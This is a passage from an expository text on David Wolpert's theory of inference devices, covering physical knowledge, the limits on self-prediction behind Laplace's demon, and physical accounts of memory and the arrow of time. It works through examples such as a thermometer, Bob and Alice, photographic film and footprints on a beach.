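If the sun has not just risen, the rock's answer to "Is it lit?" is correct. If the sun has just risen, the rock is lit but not yet hot, so its answer is "no", which is correct for "Is it dark?". The slow rock therefore weakly infers sunlight, although the perfect rock does not. This table has the same structure as Wolpert's three histories, with "lit" as 1 and "dark" as 2.

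Nobody would call a sunrise a way of asking a rock whether it is dark, and the stricter definition of a self-aware device also rules this out. Such a device must be able to give either answer to each of its questions, but the answer "yes" never follows a sunrise. But the formalism does not explain what makes a physical state a question. With the scientist, we rely on our ordinary understanding of what she has in mind.

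### Physical knowledge

Weak inference describes what a device can do across all of U. To say that someone knows the sky is blue now, we also need to specify the set of histories in which she knows it, which Wolpert calls W. He also wants to exclude a device that can only rule out colours for the sky.

For each possible value γ′ of the variable, choose a setup, and let ξ(γ′) be the set of all histories with that setup. The device physically knows that Γ = γ over W if we can make these choices so that:

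1. In every history in ξ(γ′), the device correctly answers whether Γ = γ′. This must hold for every value γ′, including in histories outside W.
2. At least one history in W belongs to ξ(γ), and the device says "yes" in every such history. In symbols, ∅ ≠ ξ(γ) ∩ W ⊆ Y⁻¹(1).
3. For every other value γ′, at least one history in W belongs to ξ(γ′), and the device says "no" in every such history. In symbols, ∅ ≠ ξ(γ′) ∩ W ⊆ Y⁻¹(−1).

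The first condition implies weak inference. It also applies to histories outside W because the person using the device has no prior reason to think that the actual history is in W. A device reliable only within W would be of little use to her if she could not tell whether the actual history was in W.

In Wolpert's example, Bob knows that the sky over Greenwich is blue. W contains the histories in which the sky is blue and cloudless and the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. In some of them, Bob asks himself whether the sky is blue and answers "yes". In others, under the same sky, he asks himself whether it is green or red and answers "no". He asks only one question in each history, so W has to contain several histories to cover the answers he would have given to the other questions. The first condition also requires Bob to be right about each colour when the sky is different.

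In the example with three histories a, b and c, only setup 1 gives correct answers to "Is it 1?", so ξ(1) = {a, c}. Only setup 2 gives a correct answer to "Is it 2?", so ξ(2) = {b}. Let W = {a, b}, the histories in which the variable is 1. Within W, setup 1 occurs only in a, where the device answers "yes", and setup 2 occurs only in b, where it answers "no". The device therefore knows over W that the variable is 1.

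The device can never know that the variable is 2, because it would have to answer "yes" with setup 2, and it answers "no" in the only history with that setup. In history c, its answer to "Is it 1?" is "no", from which anyone who knew that there were only two values could work out that the variable is 2. The definition does not count that conclusion as something the device knows.

The same result holds for the slow rock. It physically knows that it is in sunlight over the five sunlit histories, but it can never know that it is in darkness, because its answer is never "yes" when the sun has just risen. Wolpert's conclusion that a lunar rock cannot know whether it is in sunlight therefore depends both on the three conditions and on not counting the sunrise as a question. The three conditions exclude the device that answered "no" about every colour. Over any set of histories in which the sky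 has only one colour, that device knows nothing about the colour. The conditions do not exclude the forecaster who is always wrong, since we can again match each kind of sky with the opposite question.

### A thermometer that doesn't know it is above freezing

Physical knowledge avoids the problem of logical omniscience. Wolpert illustrates this with a thermometer that can show whether the temperature is exactly 10 °C. If it has two setups and the temperature may be 10, 5 or −5 °C, there are six histories.

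| | 10 °C | 5 °C | −5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to "Is it ten degrees?" | Yes | No | No |
| Answer to "Is it some other temperature?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer to "Is it above freezing?" | Yes | Yes | No |

Let W contain the two histories at 10 degrees. The thermometer meets all three conditions, so it physically knows over W that the temperature is 10 degrees. It follows that the temperature is above freezing, but neither of the thermometer's rows matches the bottom row. The thermometer gives the same answer at 5 degrees as at −5, so it cannot weakly infer whether the temperature is above freezing and therefore does not physically know that it is. A person who reads "yes" can draw that conclusion, but Wolpert does not count her reasoning as the thermometer's physical knowledge.

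The same applies to the two primes from the previous section. Suppose an agent can tell whether a number is 8,051, and somebody truthfully tells it that the product is 8,051. The agent may physically know the product. To know that the smaller factor is 83, it must also answer correctly when the product is something else. If somebody tells it that the product is 7,387, which is 83 × 89, the correct answer to "Is the smaller factor 83?" is still "yes", but an agent that can only compare numbers with 8,051 will say "no". An agent that can factorise the numbers will get both right. The definition therefore distinguishes the two agents without an explicit limit on computing power.

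A device does sometimes know the consequences of what it knows. If the thermometer could have its two setups only when the temperature was 10 degrees, its answers about freezing would never be wrong, and it would know both facts. What it knows depends on which histories U includes.

Wolpert compares physical knowledge with the five rules of S5, the logic that partitions obey.

| Rule of S5 | Does physical knowledge obey it? |
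|---|---|
| What an agent knows is true | Yes, if the variable has only one value in W |
| It knows whatever is true in all possible cases | No |
| It knows the consequences of what it knows | No |
| If it knows something, it knows that it knows it | Wolpert argues that it does |
| If it does not know something, it knows that it doesn't | Wolpert offers no definition |

The second rule fails for every mathematical truth, because a device can weakly infer only variables with at least two values, and a mathematical truth has the same value in every history. The rock therefore no longer counts as knowing that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and no mathematician does either. Wolpert says he designed physical knowledge for facts about the physical world, not for mathematics.

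His argument for the fourth rule does not work for every device. He defines the event "the device knows E" as the set of all histories with any setup that the device can use to know E, and argues that the device also knows this event. The thermometer uses both of its setups to know that the temperature is 10 degrees, so this event contains all six histories. The event therefore always happens, and no device can infer a variable with only one value. The argument does work if the setups occur only in histories in which E is true, and if there is at least one other history.

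As for the fifth rule, Wolpert says it is unclear how to express "the device does not know" as a variable. He adds that the rule cannot hold in Aumann's framework either. This second claim is mistaken if the agent's knowledge is a partition, as the earlier example of the rock at 0 °C shows.

Because the definition avoids logical omniscience, a device can know that it is both cloudy and windy without knowing that it is cloudy. When asked whether it is cloudy, it may say "no" on every calm day, whatever the sky looks like. Wolpert concedes that this is not how people ordinarily use the word "know", and he suggests a weaker definition. A "yes" about the value in question would still have to be correct everywhere, but a "no" about any other value would have to be correct only within W. The device would then know that it is cloudy, but the thermometer would also know that it is above freezing,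 since it says "yes" to "Is it ten degrees?" only when it is. For yes-or-no variables, the weaker definition makes a device that knows a true fact know whatever follows from that fact in every history, which brings back much of the logical omniscience that physical knowledge was meant to avoid.

### Knowing by deciding

A device that controls a variable can physically know that the variable has one value and also know that it has another. The planetarium operator can set up her equipment in four ways.

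| Setup | Dome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Show cloud and ask "Is it cloudy?" | Cloudy | Yes |
| Show cloud and ask "Is it clear?" | Cloudy | No |
| Show a clear sky and ask "Is it clear?" | Clear | Yes |
| Show a clear sky and ask "Is it cloudy?" | Clear | No |

Let W contain all four histories. If we choose the two setups that show cloud, she says "yes" to cloud and "no" to a clear sky, so she knows over W that the dome is cloudy. If we choose the two setups that show a clear sky, she knows over the same W that the dome is clear. In each history the dome has only one appearance, and her answer about it is correct. She can know both contradictory claims over W because she can make either one true.

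Over her four histories, the Greenwich forecaster knows neither that it will be cloudy nor that it will be clear, because the same question can lead to a "yes" or a "no" depending on the weather. She can know that it will be cloudy only if W leaves out the clear noons.

Wolpert deliberately allows contradictory knowledge so that the definition covers both control and measurements that disturb what they measure. The contradiction disappears if the variable has only one value throughout W. In the operator's case, this means we fix what the dome shows before asking what she knows about it.

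## Laplace's demon: what no device inside the world can infer

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one moment. If it could also do the calculations, he wrote, "the future just like the past would be present before its eyes". Laplace does not say in this passage whether the demon is part of the universe it predicts. If it is, it must also predict its own answers, and Wolpert proved that it then cannot predict everything, even in a deterministic universe.

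### A lamp that does the opposite

Suppose the Greenwich forecaster has a lamp on her desk that lights at noon if she says "no" at 11 o'clock and stays dark if she says "yes". If we ask her at 11 whether the lamp will be lit at noon, either answer will be wrong. Knowing how the wiring works or having a perfect simulation of her own brain doesn't help her. Wolpert points out that the program a forecaster uses could even contain the correct answer. A note on her desk might truthfully say that the lamp will be lit, but it is true only if she then says "no".

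The general proof takes the device's own answer, Y, as the variable. This variable has two probes. The correct answer to "Is the answer yes?" is Y, and the correct answer to "Is the answer no?" is −Y. To infer the variable, the device would need a setup that guarantees Y = −Y, which is impossible because Y is always 1 or −1. No device weakly infers its own answer, so no device infers every variable. The same proof applies to the lamp, because the lamp partitions the histories in the same way as the forecaster's answer.

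She does correctly answer the other question, whether the lamp will be dark. Saying "yes" makes it dark and saying "no" lights it, so either answer is correct. The perfect lunar rock failed to infer sunlight for the same reason.

Wolpert constructs a question of this kind for Laplace without a lamp. He considers every state the universe could be in at 11 o'clock with Laplace thinking "yes", and uses the laws of physics to work out the state each would lead to at noon. These noon states form a set, V′. Before 11, we ask Laplace whether the universe will be outside V′ at noon. If he is thinking "yes" at 11, he is wrong, because the universe will be inside V′. If he is thinking "no", he is also wrong as long as the laws never lead two different states to the same one, because the universe will then be outside V′.

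The proof doesn't depend on the order of events, so it also applies to observation and memory. At 1 o'clock, we could ask an observer whether the universe at noon was in a state that would not lead her to say "yes" at 1. Whether she said "yes" or "no", she would be wrong about something that had already happened.

Laplace could not overcome this limit by adding more demons. Suppose he built a second demon to predict whatever the first could not, then a third, and an overseer to choose which of them to consult. Laplace, the demons and the overseer would together still be a device that gives an answer, and that device would fail to predict a lamp wired to its answer.

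However, every variable has some device that can infer it. Wolpert showed this for variables with at least three values, and it also holds for variables with two if U contains at least three histories. For example, an assistant who hears the forecaster at 11 can predict the lamp. The theorem establishes only that each device has variables it cannot infer, so Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* overstates the result by reporting that some quantities are beyond any device inside the universe.

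Physical knowledge requires weak inference, so the theorem also implies that no device can physically know its own answer. This is odd, because a person who says "yes" would ordinarily know that she has said it. She can report it correctly a minute later, but her report is a different answer and so belongs to a different device.

### Bob and Alice

The assistant can predict the forecaster. Whether two people can predict each other depends on how freely we can choose their questions. In Wolpert's example, we ask Bob whether Alice will be thinking "yes" at a certain moment, and ask Alice whether Bob will *not* be thinking "yes" then. Each person's thought at that moment is their answer.

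| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Is Bob right? | Is Alice right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Bob is right only if his answer matches Alice's, and Alice is right only if their answers differ, so one of them must be wrong.

Wolpert's general theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, and one device infers another if it weakly infers the other's answer. Suppose two distinguishable devices do infer each other. To answer whether the second device's answer is "yes", the first must have a setup x₁ that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. To answer whether the first device's answer is "no", the second must have a setup x₂ that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history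 contains both x₁ and x₂. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

Wolpert also illustrates this with a grid of particle pairs, in which each particle's spin points up or down. We can use the same kind of grid for Bob and Alice, with Bob's setups as rows and Alice's as columns. Each cell shows whether their answers match.

| | Alice's setup 1 | Alice's setup 2 | Alice's setup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
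| Bob's setup 1 | Same | Same | Same |
| Bob's setup 2 | Different | Different | Different |

Bob infers Alice because one of his rows contains only matches and the other only mismatches. Every column crosses both of these rows, so every column contains a match and a mismatch. Alice therefore has no setup that guarantees a correct answer to either question about Bob, and adding rows or columns would not give her one.

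The proof requires the devices to be distinguishable. If a single switch sets both questions, Bob and Alice can infer each other. In one position, we ask each of them whether the other will say "yes", and they give the same answer. In the other position, we ask each whether the other will say "no", and they give opposite answers. Both are always right. Wolpert says that a device has "free will", in a limited sense, if the other devices' setups do not restrict its own. On his reading, two devices that both have free will therefore cannot infallibly predict, observe or remember each other.

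If Carol joins them, the three can infer one another in a circle, even though we can freely choose the questions of any two of them. Bob answers a question about Alice, Alice about Carol, and Carol about Bob. In the table, "yes?" means "Will the other say yes?", and "no?" means "Will the other say no?".

| Bob's question | Alice's question | Carol's question | Possible answers (Bob, Alice, Carol) |
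|---|---|---|---|
| yes? | yes? | yes? | Yes, yes, yes or no, no, no |
| yes? | no? | no? | Yes, yes, no or no, no, yes |
| no? | yes? | no? | Yes, no, no or no, yes, yes |
| no? | no? | yes? | Yes, no, yes or no, yes, no |

Everyone is right in all eight histories. Any two people can have any combination of questions, but those two questions then determine the third, because the number of "no?" questions must be even. If it were odd, going once round the circle would reverse Bob's answer an odd number of times, and he would have to disagree with himself. That is why no such circle can exist if we can choose all the questions independently. (Wolpert's printed example has only four histories, and in all of them one device gives the same answer, which his definition of a device does not allow. Adding the four histories with every answer reversed solves the problem.)

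Wolpert proves a separate limit for self-aware devices, whose definition includes their questions. If two such devices each have finitely many questions, at least one of them cannot ask about every combination of the other's question and answer, whether or not it would answer correctly. Suppose Bob has ten possible questions, each of which he may answer "yes" or "no". Alice needs twenty questions to ask about every combination of his question and answer. Bob would then need forty to do the same for her, but he has only ten.

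### Emulating another device

Weak inference concerns the value of one variable. To emulate a computer, a device must be able to work out the output for any input. Let S be the input and T the output. A device strongly infers the pair (S, T) if

for every input s and every probe δ of T there is a setup x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x, S(u) = s and Y(u) = δ(T(u)).

A device strongly infers another device if this holds when S is the other's setup and T is its answer.

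Suppose the second device is a weather program whose setup is the current weather. The first device's setup must fix the program's input, but the first device doesn't have to control the weather. Wolpert counts the current weather as part of the first device's setup, so an emulator that reads the same thermometers and barometers as the program can satisfy the definition.

If device A strongly infers device B, then A also weakly infers every variable that B weakly infers. Strong inference is also transitive, so if A strongly infers B and B strongly infers C, then A strongly infers C. Wolpert compares strong inference with a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any other computer's program. Weak inference is not transitive. If it were, Bob could infer himself by way of Alice and Carol.

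No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. To prove this, suppose they can, and choose any setup a of the first device. The second must have a setup b that forces the first into a and makes their answers differ. The first must have a setup c that forces the second into b and makes their answers agree. In any history where the first device has setup c, the second has setup b, so their answers both agree and differ, which is impossible.

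Wolpert calls a device universal for a collection of devices and variables if it strongly infers every other device in the collection and weakly infers every variable. A collection can have at most one universal device, because two would have to strongly infer each other, which is impossible. It may have none, and it never has one if it includes every variable, because no device infers its own answer.

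He jokingly calls this limit, together with the one on Bob and Alice, a "monotheism theorem". He explains in Plus Magazine that there cannot be two gods who both observe everything perfectly. The first theorem implies that even a single god could not do so from inside the universe.

To strongly infer another device, a device needs two setups for each of the other's setups, one that makes their answers agree and one that makes them differ. It therefore needs at least twice as many setups as the other device, so a device with finitely many setups cannot strongly infer a copy of itself. Wolpert treats the same computer at two times as two copies. He concludes that a physical device that was ever universal would have to be infinite, and could be universal at only one moment.

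There are input-output relations that no device can emulate. For example, let both the input and the output be the entire history of the universe. For each history, an emulator would need a setup that forces that history to occur and ensures that the device's answer is "yes" when we ask whether it has occurred. The answer would then be "yes" in every history, but a device's answer must be "no" in at least one.

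### Usually right

These theorems are about answers that are guaranteed to be correct. If we require only a high probability of being correct, the restriction in the theorem about Bob and Alice can almost disappear.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have two setups, A and B. In 94 per cent of cases both have setup A, and they give the same answer. The other three combinations each occur in 2 per cent of cases, and the two give opposite answers. With setup A, Bob correctly answers whether Alice says "yes" in 94 out of every 96 cases. With setup B, he always correctly answers whether she says "no". The same is true of Alice's answers about Bob. Both score about 0.98 on Wolpert's graded measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than tossing a coin. We can bring both scores as close to 1 as we like by making the other three combinations rarer.

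The limit is much stricter if the setups are statistically independent. If Bob and Alice each toss a fair coin to choose between their two setups, Wolpert proves that the product of their scores is at most 1/4. They can reach this limit if their answers match only when both coins land heads. Bob is then always right about whether Alice says "no" when his coin lands tails, but has only an even chance of being right about whether she says "yes" when it lands heads. Each has an average score of 1/2.

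Wolpert's proof in fact gives a simpler limit: the two scores add up to at most 1. Let z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ be the probabilities that the answers match when the coins land heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails, with Bob's coin first. Then

Bob's score is |z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄| / 2, and Alice's score is |z₁ + z₃ − z₂ − z₄| / 2.

The sum of the scores is the larger of |z₁ − z₄| and |z₂ − z₃|, and neither can exceed 1. So if Bob predicts Alice perfectly, she does no better than chance at predicting him.

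Wolpert's result sets a maximum for the product of two accuracies, although he describes it as a limit on the product of errors or uncertainties. He compares it with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which sets a minimum for the product of two uncertainties. He acknowledges that his framework cannot yet express a version of that principle because it has no measure of distance or time.

Emulation is also less useful when correctness is only probable. Wolpert constructs one device that predicts a variable almost perfectly and a second that strongly infers the first but scores 0 on that variable. The second emulates the first only in a few rare histories, and in those the first does no better than chance.

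### Earlier arguments and later responses

Karl Popper and the physicist Donald MacKay had already argued that self-prediction has limits. In 1960 MacKay argued that a prediction about someone's future could not take account of the effect of that person learning it. Wolpert replies that engineers routinely design control systems that allow for such effects. The forecaster can allow for them too. When she says that her lamp will be dark, her prediction comes true because she makes it. Wolpert also criticises Popper's argument as informal and some of its statements as formally meaningless, and notes that both men considered only prediction.

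In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by pointing out that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. If the observer has ten possible states and the rest of the system has three, the whole system has thirty, and the observer's ten states cannot distinguish them all.

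Breuer's result limits how much an observer's state can reveal at once. It does not rule out weak inference, which requires only one yes-or-no answer in each history, so a device with two possible answers can infer a variable with a thousand values. Wolpert's first theorem applies even if the device is the whole universe, whereas Breuer's argument does not, because it relies on counting what is outside the device.

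The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that the basic limit had always seemed "pretty obvious" to him and that he doubted Laplace would have disagreed, though he thought it was often useful to state the assumptions formally and work out what follows. The theorems show that the limit depends little on physics, since they hold without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for computers more powerful than any Turing machine. But the variables that the proofs construct to be impossible for a device to infer all depend on the device's own answer. The theorems therefore give the forecaster no reason to doubt her predictions about the sky, unless the sky depends on what she says. Wolpert himself says that the limits are often irrelevant, because we usually want a device to infer particular variables and not every possible one.

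Others drew much larger conclusions from Wolpert's theorems. The physicist Philippe Binder's commentary "Theories of almost everything", published in *Nature* in October 2008, summarised the theorems and put them in context, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo (*UH Hilo's Binder explains the "Theories of almost everything" in Nature*, 2008). Scientific American reported Binder's suggestion that the best physicists looking for unified laws could hope for was a theory of almost everything. The blog Rationally Speaking (2008) told its readers to "call off the search for a theory of everything".

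This does not follow from the theorems, which limit what a device can infer about the course of events, not what the laws of physics can be. In Wolpert's framework, the laws are the same in every history in U, so they are not a variable that a device could fail to infer. If we enlarge U to include histories with different laws, which laws hold becomes a variable, but Wolpert's result implies that some device can infer it.

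## Footprints, film and computer memory: when a present state remembers

Footprints on a beach can show where someone walked this morning, but not where someone will walk this afternoon. Wolpert's inference devices cannot explain this difference, because weak inference is the same condition for memory as for prediction. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) also starts from a definition that treats past and future alike, then looks for the physical systems that satisfy it.

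In this definition, a memory system is any physical system whose present state carries information about the outside world at some other time, past or future. M is the memory system and W is the outside world. Subscripts give the time, so m₀ is the memory's state now and w₁ is the world's state at the other time, t₁. A third time, t₂, lies beyond t₁ in the same direction, so if t₁ was yesterday, t₂ was earlier still.

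A memory system must carry information about something other than itself, so a half-melted block of ice is not a memory of its own earlier, more solid state. Unlike an inference device, a memory system does not have to answer questions.

### Restricted mutual information

What we can learn from a memory often depends on some further fact. Suppose we read one bit in a computer's random-access memory (RAM), where a running program keeps its data, to find out what value a second bit had a millisecond ago. One tenth of the time, the computer is running a program that has just copied the second bit into the first. The rest of the time, it runs programs that leave the two bits unrelated.

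If we don't know which program is running, the first bit matches the earlier value of the second 55 per cent of the time, and their mutual information is only 0.007 bit. If we know that the copying program is running, their mutual information is 1 bit. Wolpert and Kipper call the second value the restricted mutual information, written I_C(A; B), where C is the condition that must hold. To calculate it, we discard every case in which C fails and calculate the mutual information from the rest.

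The more familiar conditional mutual information averages over the cases where C holds and the cases where it fails, which here gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 bit. Wolpert and Kipper prefer the restricted version because they want conditions that are sufficient for a memory to work. While the copying program is running, the first bit is a perfect memory of the second, however rarely the program runs. Wolpert and Kipper leave open how the memory's user learns that C holds, and allow that the user may just assume it.

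### Three types of memory

| Type | What the user relies on | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The memory's present state | I(W₁; M₀) is large when m₀ is in some set M* | Every accurate example they know is also type 3 |
| 2 | The memory's present state and a fact about the rest of the world now | I(W₁; M₀) is large when w₀ is in some set W* | RAM |
| 3 | The memory's present state, which shows that it was earlier in a known ready state | Given in full below | Film, footprints |

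"Large" can mean close to the maximum that the number of possible states allows.

The bit of RAM is a type 2 memory, and W* is the set of states in which the copying program is running. This type of memory works equally well for the future. If the program is about to copy the first bit into a third, the first bit's present value is also the value that the third will have a millisecond from now. This is Laplace's method applied to a small system that engineers have protected from outside interference. Wolpert and Kipper also count climate predictions as type 2, although these are less exact because we know much less about the present state of the climate than of a computer.

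The definitions of types 1 and 2 are symmetric in time because they allow t₁ to come before or after the present. A type 1 memory of the future would be an object whose present state, by itself, revealed a lot about a later state of something else. Wolpert and Kipper know of no such object.

### A film that may not have been blank

Suppose a photographic film can record one of four equally likely scenes, each producing a different picture. If the film was certainly blank before the exposure, the picture identifies the scene and carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about it.

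Now suppose that somebody may have loaded a used film by mistake. A used film already has one of the four pictures on it, at random, and no longer reacts to light. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the film was blank, the picture matches the scene 85 per cent of the time: the 80 per cent, plus a quarter of the other 20 per cent. Each of the other three scenes has a probability of 5 per cent. The remaining uncertainty is

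0.85 log₂(1/0.85) + 3 × 0.05 log₂(1/0.05) = 0.85 bit,

so the picture carries 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits.

| Chance that the film was blank | Information about the scene |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits |
| 99% | 1.92 bits |
| 80% | 1.15 bits |
| 50% | 0.45 bit |
| 0% | 0 bits |

The picture may look the same in every row, but the rows differ in how sure we are of the film's ready state, its state before the exposure. Similarly, we needed to know a thermometer's initial temperature to work out the original temperature of the water it was dipped in.

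Wolpert and Kipper write the ready state as m†. A type 3 memory has a ready state m† and a set M* of present states such that:

1. If m₁ = m† and m₀ is in M*, then I(W₁; M₀) is large.
2. There is a set M′ of memory states such that, for every m₀ in M*:
   - (a) P(m₂ in M′ | m₀) is close to 1.
   - (b) For every m₂ in M′, P(m₁ = m† | m₂, m₀) is close to 1.
   - (c) Once we know m₀ and that m₁ = m†, learning m₂ tells us nothing more about w₁.

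For the film, M* contains the four clear pictures, and M′ contains the states of the raw materials from which the factory can make blank film. The first condition holds because a picture on a previously blank film carries 2 bits. Condition 2a means that the materials were almost certainly usable, and 2b means that usable materials almost certainly became a film that was still blank just before the exposure. Condition 2c simplifies the proof.

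The proof shows that type 3 is a special case of type 1, so the picture is informative even if nobody checked the film beforehand. Conditions 2a and 2b make it very probable, given only the picture, that the film was blank. By 2c, the earlier history of the materials then makes no difference. We can therefore learn almost as much about the scene from the picture as if we knew the film had been blank. If the probabilities in 2a and 2b are both 99 per cent, the film was blank with a probability of at least 98 per cent, and in this example the picture carries at least 1.86 bits about the scene.

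### How the tide prepares a beach

The ready state of a beach is the smooth surface that the tide leaves. The waves turn any surface in M′ into more or less this same smooth one. M′ includes flat sand, sandcastles and sand trampled by a crowd, but not a pit tens of metres deep, which the tide could not fill.

The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the differences between the earlier surfaces must survive in the detailed motion of the water and sand. The entropy of the beach's surface pattern, which measures how many patterns are possible and how likely each one is, falls as the waves smooth it, but the joint entropy of the beach and the waves rises. This agrees with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system almost never decreases. The reverse process, in which waves carve yesterday's footprints into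 a smooth beach, would lower the total entropy.

Wolpert and Kipper conclude that a type 3 memory records only the past, because the process that reliably puts it into its ready state runs only in the direction of increasing total entropy. They give the same explanation for a flash drive, which an electronic process sets to all zeros before use.

A ready state can be disordered. Suppose we find that stones from a cave's roof spell "Help!" on the floor. The ready state here is a random scatter of stones, which has a higher entropy than the message. Fallen stones almost always lie at random, so we infer that a person moved these.

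Wolpert and Kipper think that human memory is probably type 3 as well, because it is detailed and concerns only the past, although scientists know little about how the brain stores it. This argument assumes that there is no fourth type of memory, which they say they have not proved. They also have not proved that a type 3 memory of the future is impossible, but they see no mechanism that could prepare one.

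### The Past Hypothesis

To be sure that a film was blank, we might consult a note from someone who checked it. But the note is also a record, so we would need to know that its paper had been blank, and so on. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer end this regress with the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the very early universe had extremely low entropy. They treat that beginning as the ready state of the whole universe, then add the time-symmetric laws of physics and give equal probability to every microscopic state that fits the hypothesis. Together these assumptions assign a probability to every statement about the history of the universe. Loewer argues that the histories compatible with the present branch much more towards the future than towards the past, so we can infer more about the past than about the future from the present.

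People could read footprints long before anyone had thought of the Past Hypothesis. Albert replies that they did not need to reason from it. The universe's low-entropy beginning makes it likely that recording devices were in their ready states, and people are built to make inferences that rely on this.

Wolpert and Kipper instead object that we can know more about a system's past than its future even when its entropy isn't increasing. Albert's example is a half-melted block of ice on the floor of a warm room. We can infer that it was probably less melted a few minutes ago because its entropy is increasing. But the entropy of the weather stays roughly constant, since the Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates waste heat, and we still know far more about the weather five weeks ago than about the weather five weeks from now. Loewer limits his claim to nearly isolated systems, which excludes most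 of what people learn about. Wolpert and Kipper's own account avoids the problem because it requires entropy to increase only while the memory is being prepared, regardless of how the entropy of the weather itself changes.

### A turnstile between two chambers

Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, argue that a memory need not be prepared or erased by a process that increases entropy. Their example is a sealed box of gas with two chambers and most of the particles in the left one. A rotor in the gap between the chambers turns one position forward when a particle moves right and one back when a particle moves left. The rotor is fully reversible, and nobody resets it.

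Suppose the rotor starts at 0, is now at 30 and will later reach 50. Subtracting the starting position from the present one shows that a net 30 particles have moved right, and subtracting the present position from the later one shows that a net 20 more will. The rotor therefore seems to remember the future as well as the past. The second calculation requires knowing that the rotor will reach 50, but the first requires knowing that it started at 0, and the laws of motion treat the two facts alike.

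Mlodinow and Brun distinguish the two cases with a requirement they call generality. A memory must be able to record more than one course of events without anyone adjusting it for each one. A camera that needed a different chip for every scene would fail this requirement, as would a meter that never touched the gas but had been preset to show the right numbers.

Mlodinow and Brun test the rotor by slightly changing the particles' positions at the reference time. If we make the change at the start, the gas still spreads to the right and the rotor still counts the crossings. If we make it at the later time and calculate backwards, almost any change, however small, gives a history in which the particles do not gather in the left chamber and the gas was spread even more evenly earlier. They reject all such histories because entropy does not increase from the reading to the reference time. Only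 the original history remains, so the rotor is not a general memory of the future, since it works for only one.

The rotor would still count every crossing correctly in the histories Mlodinow and Brun reject, so their conclusion depends on requiring entropy to increase. In *Why We Can't Remember the Future*, an article in the magazine Physics, the physicist Lorenzo Maccone similarly suggests that they introduce an arrow of time "surreptitiously". Wolpert and Kipper object that Mlodinow and Brun build the second law into their definition of a memory and so overlook memories like RAM that work in both directions. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, adds that they don't explain how anyone knows the rotor's starting position, which is the problem of the ready state again.

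### Balls and pendulums

In *Memory and entropy* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli focuses more on explaining why the world contains so many unintended traces of the past than on defining memory. He imagines fast, heavy balls bouncing around a room in which pendulums hang almost still. Now and then a ball hits a pendulum and sets it swinging. A pendulum that is swinging widely is a trace of a collision until friction stops it.

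In thermodynamic terms, the balls are hot and the pendulums are cold. Rovelli shows that three conditions are enough to produce traces:

- The two systems interact so rarely that their temperatures stay different throughout the period in question.
- The system that leaves the traces is hotter than the one that keeps them.
- The colder system takes longer to settle down than the traces need to last.

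If the balls and pendulums were equally hot, a collision would be as likely to slow a pendulum as to speed it up, and a wide swing would not indicate a recent collision. In Wolpert and Kipper's terms, friction puts each pendulum into its ready state and eventually erases the trace.

Rovelli also derives a limit on the information that such traces can hold:

I < [C(Tₑ − Tₘ)² / (k Tₑ Tₘ)] × (1 − e^(−τₘ/τₑₘ)).

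Tₑ and Tₘ are the temperatures of the environment and the memory, C is the memory's heat capacity and k is Boltzmann's constant. The memory reaches internal equilibrium in time τₘ, and the two systems reach a common temperature in time τₑₘ. The limit comes from the increase in entropy as heat flows into the memory. Rovelli regards this increase as the only possible source of the information.

For example, just over a gram of sand has a heat capacity of 1 joule per kelvin. If the sand is at 300 kelvin, the environment is at 330 kelvin and τₑₘ is a hundred times τₘ, the limit is nearly 10¹⁹ bits. A footprint holds far less, so in everyday cases the formula matters mainly because it gives a limit of zero when the temperatures are equal.

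### A picture without an exposure

Ebtekar argues that the second law alone cannot explain why memories are of the past. The joint entropy of two systems is

H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − I(A; B).

Let A be the film and B the scene, which is equally likely to be any of the four. While the film is blank, the joint entropy is 0 + 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Now suppose a picture of the scene appears on the film while it is in a closed drawer and no light has reached it. The joint entropy is then 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. Total entropy has not decreased, so the second law permits this.

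The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that two systems can lose information about each other while isolated but can gain it only through an interaction. Its proof assumes that each system's next state depends only on its own present state and on whatever it interacts with.

Wolpert and Kipper's conditions have the same gap. We can be as confident that tomorrow's tide will smooth the beach as we are that yesterday's did. The beach therefore has a known ready state in the future as well as the past, and it satisfies conditions 2a and 2b in both directions. It doesn't record the future because it fails condition 1, since today's footprints are unrelated to where people will walk after tomorrow's tide. Wolpert and Kipper attribute the asymmetry to the preparation of the ready state, but this example suggests that it arises because the beach is not correlated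 with events that have not yet affected it.

Ebtekar also criticises Wolpert's 1992 argument about preparing a memory. Nearly all real processes increase entropy, so it is no surprise that this preparation does too, and a perfectly efficient preparation would be reversible.

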